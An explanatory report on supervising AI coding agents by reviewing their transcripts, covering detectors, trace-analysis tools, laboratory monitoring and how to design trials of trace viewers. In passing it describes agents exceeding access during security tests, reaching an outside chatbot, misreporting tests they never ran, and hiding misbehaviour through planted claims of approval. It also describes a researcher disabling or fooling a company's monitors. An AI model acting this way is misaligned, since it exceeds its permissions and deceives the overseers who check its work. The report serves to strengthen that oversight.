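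Unusual runs also aren't necessarily bad. An agent that finds an elegant new way to fix a bug may score high, while the shop run would probably score low because so many successful repairs follow the same pattern. The choice of training runs matters too. Zhang and colleagues verified theirs, but if a team trained a detector on whatever its reviewers had approved, the detector would treat the reviewers' most common oversights as normal.

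### Searching and grouping a whole collection

Rules and anomaly scores deal with runs one at a time. Other tools let a person question a whole collection and read a few runs from each group of similar ones. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduces one of these, Docent, and notes that a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. (Transluce is a research organization that builds tools for understanding AI systems.)

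A Docent user asks a question in ordinary language, and a coding agent turns it into a plan. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the plan combines queries, which select, count or sort runs much like a database search, and reading steps, which send material and a question to a language model. The user can inspect each step and can require approval before any model starts reading.

The company behind the online shop might use this plan, with invented numbers:

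| Step | What happens | What a person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Select the 400 runs that changed pricing code | Whether 400 is a plausible number |
| Reading | For each run, ask which tests ran after the last edit and whether any loaded a customer | The quoted evidence for a few runs |
| Query | Collect the 400 answers | Whether any run has no answer |
| Reading | Sort the answers into groups | Some runs from every group, including the small ones |

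The shop run would belong to a group such as "tests call the pricing function directly". A reader who found the remaining bug in one run from that group would have reason to doubt all the others. The main advantage of grouping is that one discovery can apply to a hundred runs.

Grouping also removes repetitive reading. Almost a fifth of the failures examined in *SWE-Marathon* happened before the agent did anything, and a person who recognized that group could set it aside after opening a handful of the runs. Transluce suggests splitting large groups until each covers a failure specific enough for a developer to see what to fix.

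In this plan, though, the last step uses only the 400 answers, not the runs. If the model missed something in its first reading, no group can be based on it. A supervisor who suspects this can ask the model a different question about the same runs, or read a few runs from the group labelled as having no problems.

Samples also need checking, because they may not be random. One of Transluce's example scripts has a step called "Sample 100 transcripts" that takes the first 100 in order of their identifiers. That is fine if the identifiers are random, but if they follow the date or the task, the 100 runs could all come from the same morning or the same project, and the 3-divided-by-n rule wouldn't apply.

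Inspect Scout is a similar tool from Meridian Labs for people who use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models. SkillsMP's *inspect-scout* describes it as a library that searches transcripts for text patterns, has language models analyse them, and processes many at once. It makes sense to start with the text search, which can cover every run, and then have a model read only the runs where the wording matters.

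### Reports in layers

Someone briefing colleagues on a thousand runs needs something shorter than a table of results. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) produce reports in three layers. The bottom layer contains the original traces, with each message in its own file. The middle layer contains a report for each task, in which a model compares several attempts and explains why they failed or succeeded. The top layer is one overview of all the tasks. A reader starts with the overview and goes down a layer to check a claim.

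Lin and colleagues designed these reports for another agent, which used them to improve a coding agent's harness. After ten rounds, the success rate on 89 tasks had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, so the reports probably contained useful information. The agent was better at predicting which tasks its changes would fix than which they would break. Nobody tested whether the reports help people find problems faster, but the structure suits people too, because a manager can read the overview and an engineer can trace a claim to the command behind it.

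For that to work, each claim has to link to particular steps. A sentence such as "agents often skip tests when the build is slow" should come with the number of runs it is based on and a link to the relevant step in each. In Docent, a model's citations appear as clickable links into the transcript, according to Transluce's *Search and clustering*.

### How far to trust a model's reading

A link shows that the quoted words are in the trace, but they may still be false, because Dai and colleagues found that models often quote the agent's own narration. If the shop agent's closing message says that customers with a zero discount now pay full price, a model could quote that message accurately as evidence even if they don't.

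Accuracy also varies with what the model has to find and how it reads. Yang and colleagues' checker was right on 91% of the claims it flagged in agents' reports, while GPT-5.4 was right on only 7% of the steps it flagged when reading whole traces of work on GitHub issues.

Even the good results depend on how common unfaithful reports are. If the 87% and 91% applied to whole reports, 37% of which were unfaithful, the false-alarm rate would be about 5%. In a collection where only 1% of reports were unfaithful, about 15% of the reports the same checker flagged would actually be unfaithful. A supervisor therefore needs to know the share of bad runs in the test to make much use of a published accuracy figure.

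The wording of the question also matters. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one, and recommends asking for data instead. For example, to find out whether one agent explores less than another before editing, a supervisor can have the model measure exploration in each run separately and then look at the resulting chart. A model is also more likely to invent an answer when the transcripts can't answer the question.

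People may not correct these mistakes. The display with green ticks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, and programmers who had TypeSlicer's slices often never opened the full program. Neither study tested summaries of large collections, where opening the original takes more effort and people are probably more tempted to skip it.

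A team can check whether its readers are doing this by recording how often they disagree with the detector. In the example of 209 flags, a careful reader should reject about 200. If the reader confirms 80, either bad runs are much more common than assumed or the reader is accepting flags without checking them properly. A second person can find out which by checking some of the 80 without seeing the detector's explanation.

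Docent can store people's judgements as labels beside the model's, so a team can measure how well the two agree. Transluce also offers tools for turning a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the model to follow. Disagreements show where the definition is unclear. But if people see the model's verdict before they write their labels, good agreement may just mean they copied it.

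### Keeping some reading random

Reviewers who spend all their time on the runs a detector flags won't learn what it misses, even if the detector works. The 90% catch rate in the example applies to the kinds of problem that someone thought to test, and the rate for a new kind could be close to zero.

Suppose a change to the harness causes agents in 2% of runs, or 200 runs, to report tests they never ran, and the detector wasn't built to notice this. It would flag these runs no more often than good ones, so it would flag about four, and the supervisor would be reading those four for other problems. The other 196 would go unread. If the supervisor also reads 150 unflagged runs at random, they have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the affected runs. The random sample takes 25 hours a month and the flagged runs take 35, for a total of 60 hours.

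Random reading is less useful for confirming that a detector catches rare problems. If a supervisor reads 300 unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, there could be up to 97 bad runs among the 9,791 unflagged ones. The detector flagged nine bad runs, so its catch rate could be as low as 8%. Measuring that rate requires a set of runs already known to be bad. Even if the detector catches 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 96%. Real problems may also be harder to spot than the ones in the set.

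Results from flagged runs and randomly chosen runs also need separate records. Someone who finds nine bad runs among 209 flagged ones and none among 150 random ones might report that nine of 359, or 2.5%, were bad. But that percentage depends on how many runs of each kind the team chose to read. Estimating how often agents go wrong requires either using only the random sample or weighting each group properly.

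### How laboratories review their own agents

AI companies have this problem on the largest scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

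Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent missed a set from other tests with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

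Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from sub-agents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken people 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a sensible test of a detector, but four is a small sample. A detector that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these looked like. Ordinary teams may learn more from the gap in the original search. A detector can't flag a run it was never given, so it helps to compare the number of runs searched with an independent count, such as one from the system that starts them.

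A flag also has to lead to a decision. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI report about an agent that used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A team that expects to intervene should decide beforehand who may stop a run and what evidence that person needs.

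Rein mainly argues that an agent might try to mislead whoever reads its record. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, but future ones may leave less as agents get better at concealment. He recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, and the tools that record and display them as critical to security. This matters especially when a model reads the trace. For example, an agent could write in a file comment that a person had already approved a change, and the model might then treat the change as approved.

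An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers how the company monitors its own use of its models, including automated monitoring of transcripts after the event, reviews of pull requests, and classifiers that block actions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher tested some of this monitoring by working inside Anthropic for several weeks and playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered their notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. Across the four companies it studied, METR found that monitoring had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

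In October 2026, METR also published a review of the part of the August report that contains the appendix on monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its monitoring and didn't sample any runs themselves.

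Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change. METR took on the work before Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

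## Testing whether a trace tool improves supervision

A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by giving them something to catch. A team can test a trace viewer in the same way, but most studies of viewers have set people an easier task. Here are three questions someone could ask a supervisor about the shop run:

- Which file did the agent change?
- Customers with a zero discount still pay $72 for an $80 order. Why?
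- The agent says it has finished. Should the team accept its work?

Naming the file requires looking up a fact in the trace. Explaining the $72 requires diagnosing a failure, but the supervisor already knows from the question that something is wrong and where the problem appears. Deciding whether to accept the work requires judging it with no hint that a fault exists.

### What the studies measured

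In the last column, the result with the comparison tool comes before the result with the new one.

| Outcome | Study | People | Compared with | Material | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Zhao and colleagues | 8 | The agent's own dashboard | Finished machine-learning runs | 145 and 90 seconds per question; 80% and 93% correct |
| Lookup | Jyu and colleagues | 5 | Command-line viewer | Sets of 25 runs | 2 and 21 of 25 features found |
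| Lookup and general understanding | Hutter and Pradel | 12 | Raw logs | One run stuck in a loop | 64% and 67% |
| Lookup and diagnosis | Yan and colleagues | 20 | The agent's ordinary display | Ten fragments of coding sessions | 99.7 and 44.0 seconds per question; 76% and 95% correct |
| Diagnosis | Hutter and Pradel | 11 | Raw logs | Two runs broken by harness bugs | 2 of 12 and 6 of 10 bugs found |
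| Diagnosis | Joshi | 10 developers | A chatbot's explanation | Short programming exercises | 68% and 89% correct |
| Diagnosis | Epperson and colleagues | 6 | The same tool without resets or overview | Failed runs by teams of agents | Equally good descriptions of errors |
| Verdict | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Standard log | Web research, half of it wrong | 13 of 24 errors caught with each |
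| Verdict | Zhang, Hwang and Nam | 14 | Log and links | Web research | 42 and 46 of 56 answers right in the end |

The clearest gains are in lookup, where people were faster and more accurate. Some of the gains in diagnosis are just as large, but they were measured with small groups of people or on simple failures. Neither study of verdicts found a clear gain in accuracy, and neither used coding runs.

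Lookup is still worth measuring because supervisors do it often. Yan and colleagues watched eight experienced users work with VibeTrace and found that they mostly used the trace to answer specific questions instead of reconstructing the whole run. But fast answers help with a verdict only if the supervisor asks the right questions. In the last of the Microsoft studies, participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

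A trace also lacks some of the information a reviewer needs to reach a verdict. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven kinds of information that reviewers look for and compares them with what an agent's trace records. The trace fully supplies only one, the code's origin (the agent, the model and the task prompt), and partly supplies most of the others. For example, it can show that a test passed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the test exercised the change.

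### Rechecking the AgentStepper result

Hutter and Pradel report that people found significantly more harness bugs with AgentStepper. For each bug, one of six people using raw logs found it, compared with three of five using AgentStepper. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a split.

Suppose the tool made no difference. The same four people would then have found the bug whichever group they were in, and only the assignment to groups determined how many of them had raw logs. There are 330 ways to choose four people out of eleven, and they divide like this:

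| Successful people who had raw logs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ways | 5 | 60 | 150 | 100 | 15 |

The study's result of one accounts for 60 of the 330 ways. A two-sided test also counts every other result, in either direction, that is no more likely than this one. That gives 5 + 60 + 15 = 80 ways, for a p-value of 80/330, or 0.24. If AgentStepper had no effect, a split at least this unusual would happen about a quarter of the time. With groups this small, all five AgentStepper users would have had to find the bug to bring the p-value below the usual limit of 0.05.

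For the two bugs combined, 2 of 12 attempts succeeded with raw logs and 6 of 10 with the trace tool, and the same calculation gives a p-value of 0.07. One more success with raw logs would have raised it to 0.19. The calculation also treats the 22 attempts as if they came from 22 people, but there were only eleven. Someone who is good at finding bugs is likely to find both, so the uncertainty is usually larger than such a test suggests.

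Hutter and Pradel instead used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of scores. Its usual approximate form gives p-values of about 0.19 for either bug alone and 0.04 for the two combined, so they may have pooled the attempts. Fisher's test is cautious with small samples, and neither Fisher p-value shows that AgentStepper doesn't work. A rise from 17% to 60% would be very valuable if replicated. The study is a good reason to run a larger one, but a team shouldn't choose a tool based on it.

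### What older research suggests

Teachers have used algorithm animations for decades, and researchers have tested them more often than they have tested agent viewers. Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko reviewed 24 experiments on these animations. According to *Visualization of Constraint Handling Rules* (2017), the review found that what students did with the animations affected learning more than what the animations showed.

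Later results fit this. *Teaching Algorithm Design* (2024) covers 15 studies of such visualizations in algorithms courses. Students generally liked them, but few of the studies measured learning. Three found an improvement, though only one of these used a statistical test. A fourth found no significant benefit. In a fifth, students worked more efficiently but did no better, much like people using the new display in the last Microsoft study. Learning improved significantly when a visualization made students predict what would happen next. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) cites work by Naps and colleagues that ranks ways of using a visualization from least to most active: viewing it, answering questions about it, changing it, constructing one, and presenting one. The more active uses tend to be more effective.

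Learning an algorithm isn't the same as judging an agent's work, but the comparison suggests testing a viewer that asks questions. It could ask the supervisor what a customer with a zero discount should pay, then run the code and show the result. Supervisors without the viewer should get the same questions. Otherwise the trial can't distinguish the effect of the picture from the effect of having to think.

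Research on visualizing software offers less help, since its inventors long relied on case studies, as Cornelissen and colleagues found for program traces.

### Choosing the runs

The runs should come from the team's own projects and be as long as the ones it supervises. Some faulty runs can be real ones that passed their tests but later turned out to be wrong, like the shop run. The team can make others by introducing an error partway through a run and letting the agent continue, so that the later steps and the closing report are consistent with the error.

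Seeded errors can sometimes be found without checking the work, as Xu and Gao showed with a simple word-counting program. Before the trial, someone can try to pick out the altered runs without such checks. If that person succeeds, participants may too. The errors should also vary in kind, because a forgotten requirement or an edited test is easier to miss than a wrong total.

The test should include clean runs, meaning runs without faults, because otherwise a supervisor who rejected every run would get a perfect score. The clean runs should come from the same agent as the faulty ones, and some should look messy, with failed commands and abandoned attempts that the agent recovered from. Participants shouldn't know what share of the runs is faulty, because people who expect half the runs to be wrong will probably check more carefully than they do at work.

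The trial also has to use the viewer's actual output. In the Microsoft studies, the researchers wrote the summaries and annotations by hand. A working tool will sometimes summarize a step incorrectly or highlight the wrong step, and the trial should include those mistakes.

### Choosing the comparison

In a test of a new trace viewer, the comparison group should have everything a careful supervisor already uses: the diff, the tests, a searchable log, a chatbot that can read the trace, and permission to run the code. Any new viewer will look good compared with only a raw log, which nobody would choose to read. In Joshi's study, a chatbot's explanation alone gave developers more than half of the accuracy gain they got from the generated report.

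Estes and colleagues plan a trial in which reviewers of real agent pull requests will see the diff alone, the raw trace, or a short summary with links to the steps behind each item. The raw-trace group is useful because it separates the benefit of having a trace from the benefit of the summary. Comparison with the diff-only group can show whether the extra reading does any harm.

A language model should also judge the same runs alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. If the model alone catches more faults than supervisors do with the viewer, the team should find out why before it buys the viewer.

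Participants should be assigned to tools at random. Hutter and Pradel assigned people to groups by background to keep the groups similar. This made sense with twelve people, particularly as those who knew more about agents generally scored higher on the comprehension task. Pairing people with similar experience and tossing a coin within each pair would achieve the same balance without leaving the choice to the researchers.

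Participants also need time to practice. Participants in the AgentStepper study had three minutes to get used to their tools, and those in the AgentGUI study had five, while someone who will use a viewer for months can spend an hour learning it.

### What to record

Before the trial starts, the team should choose the measure that matters most to it as the main one. Estes and colleagues chose how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, because overall accuracy can hide these errors. A team also needs to measure false alarms. Suppose a trace viewer raises the share of faulty runs that supervisors catch from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of good runs they reject from 10% to 40%. In 100 runs, ten of them faulty, supervisors would catch two more faulty runs and reject 27 more good ones.

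Tests should give people about as much time to check each answer as they would spend in ordinary work. Many of the Microsoft participants used their five minutes per answer to do the task themselves on the web. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use. A team can make the effort more realistic by mixing test runs into ordinary work, provided that someone stops the seeded errors before they reach the product.

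Confidence is easiest to score as a probability. After each verdict, the supervisor states the chance, from 0 to 1, that the work is correct. The score is the squared difference between that number and the true outcome, which is 1 for correct work and 0 for faulty work. Accepting a faulty run at 0.9 scores 0.81, while accepting it at 0.6 scores 0.36. Lower scores are better. A viewer that makes people surer of their mistakes will raise the average score even if they catch as many faults as before.

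Someone who doesn't know which tool a participant used should grade any written answers.

### How many judgements a trial needs

Suppose supervisors catch 60% of faulty runs now, and the team wants to know whether a viewer raises this to 80%. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is:

```
n = ( 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )²
    -------------------------------------------------------------
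                            (p₂ − p₁)²
```

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.8 and p is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The team would need 82 independent judgements of faulty runs in each group. To detect a rise to only 70%, it would need 356 in each group.

The last Microsoft study collected 24 judgements of wrong answers for each display. A study of that size would detect a rise from 60% to 80% only about a third of the time.

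If each person judges m faulty runs, the judgements aren't independent, and the team should multiply their number by:

```
1 + (m − 1) × r
```

where r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. With six faulty runs each and an r of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. Each group then needs 164 judgements, or 28 people. If everyone also judges six clean runs and each run takes 20 minutes, the trial uses 224 hours of people's time.

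Few teams have the resources for that, but a smaller team can spread the work out. Each week, six supervisors could each judge one faulty run with the viewer and one without it, in random order and never the same run twice. After 14 weeks they would have 84 judgements of each kind. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the effect of differing ability, so the multiplier matters less. The result would apply only to those six people, but they are the ones the team needs to know about. They should fix the number of weeks in advance, because checking the results every week and stopping at the first significant p-value would too often lead them to find an effect that isn't there.

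### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

A trial of diagnosis also needs a way to mark the answers, and careful people can disagree about which step caused a failure. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid the disagreement by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. A model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The test program restores the state from just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue from there five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point, as a placebo:

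```
causal repair = success rate with the new action
                − success rate with the original action
```

The placebo controls for successes the agent would have had anyway. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without a repair.

The runs take place in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. After each replacement, four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original action.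 Someone grading answers by location might have called that one nearly right, although it made the outcome worse.

Across 62 failures, the models' average causal repair ranged from 32 to 51 percentage points. No difference between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis estimate that it would take about 84 failures to distinguish two models ten points apart.

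They also tested models as live supervisors on the same failures, mixed with 25 successful runs. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. For GPT-6.1 Sol, causal repair on the failing runs fell from 45 points as a diagnoser to 31 as a live supervisor. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. The supervisors raised false alarms on one to eight of the 25 successful runs. So for at least one model, a high score for explaining known failures doesn't guarantee a high score for preventing them, and a team can't assume it does for people either.

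People could take the same test with and without a trace viewer, and nobody would have to grade their explanations. But a successful repair doesn't always show what originally caused the failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step may make the run succeed.

The method also depends on restoring the earlier state exactly, which is much easier in a simulated shop than in a real project. Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed runs with the original settings. Of the 47 runs with fewer than 20 interactions, 38 matched the recording in every check, but only 4 of the 24 longer runs did. A trial limited to runs that replay exactly could therefore exclude most of the long runs, the ones supervisors most need help with. Resetting the random numbers before each interaction raised the count for long runs to 21 of 24, so a team planning such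 a trial should control the random numbers from the start of recording.
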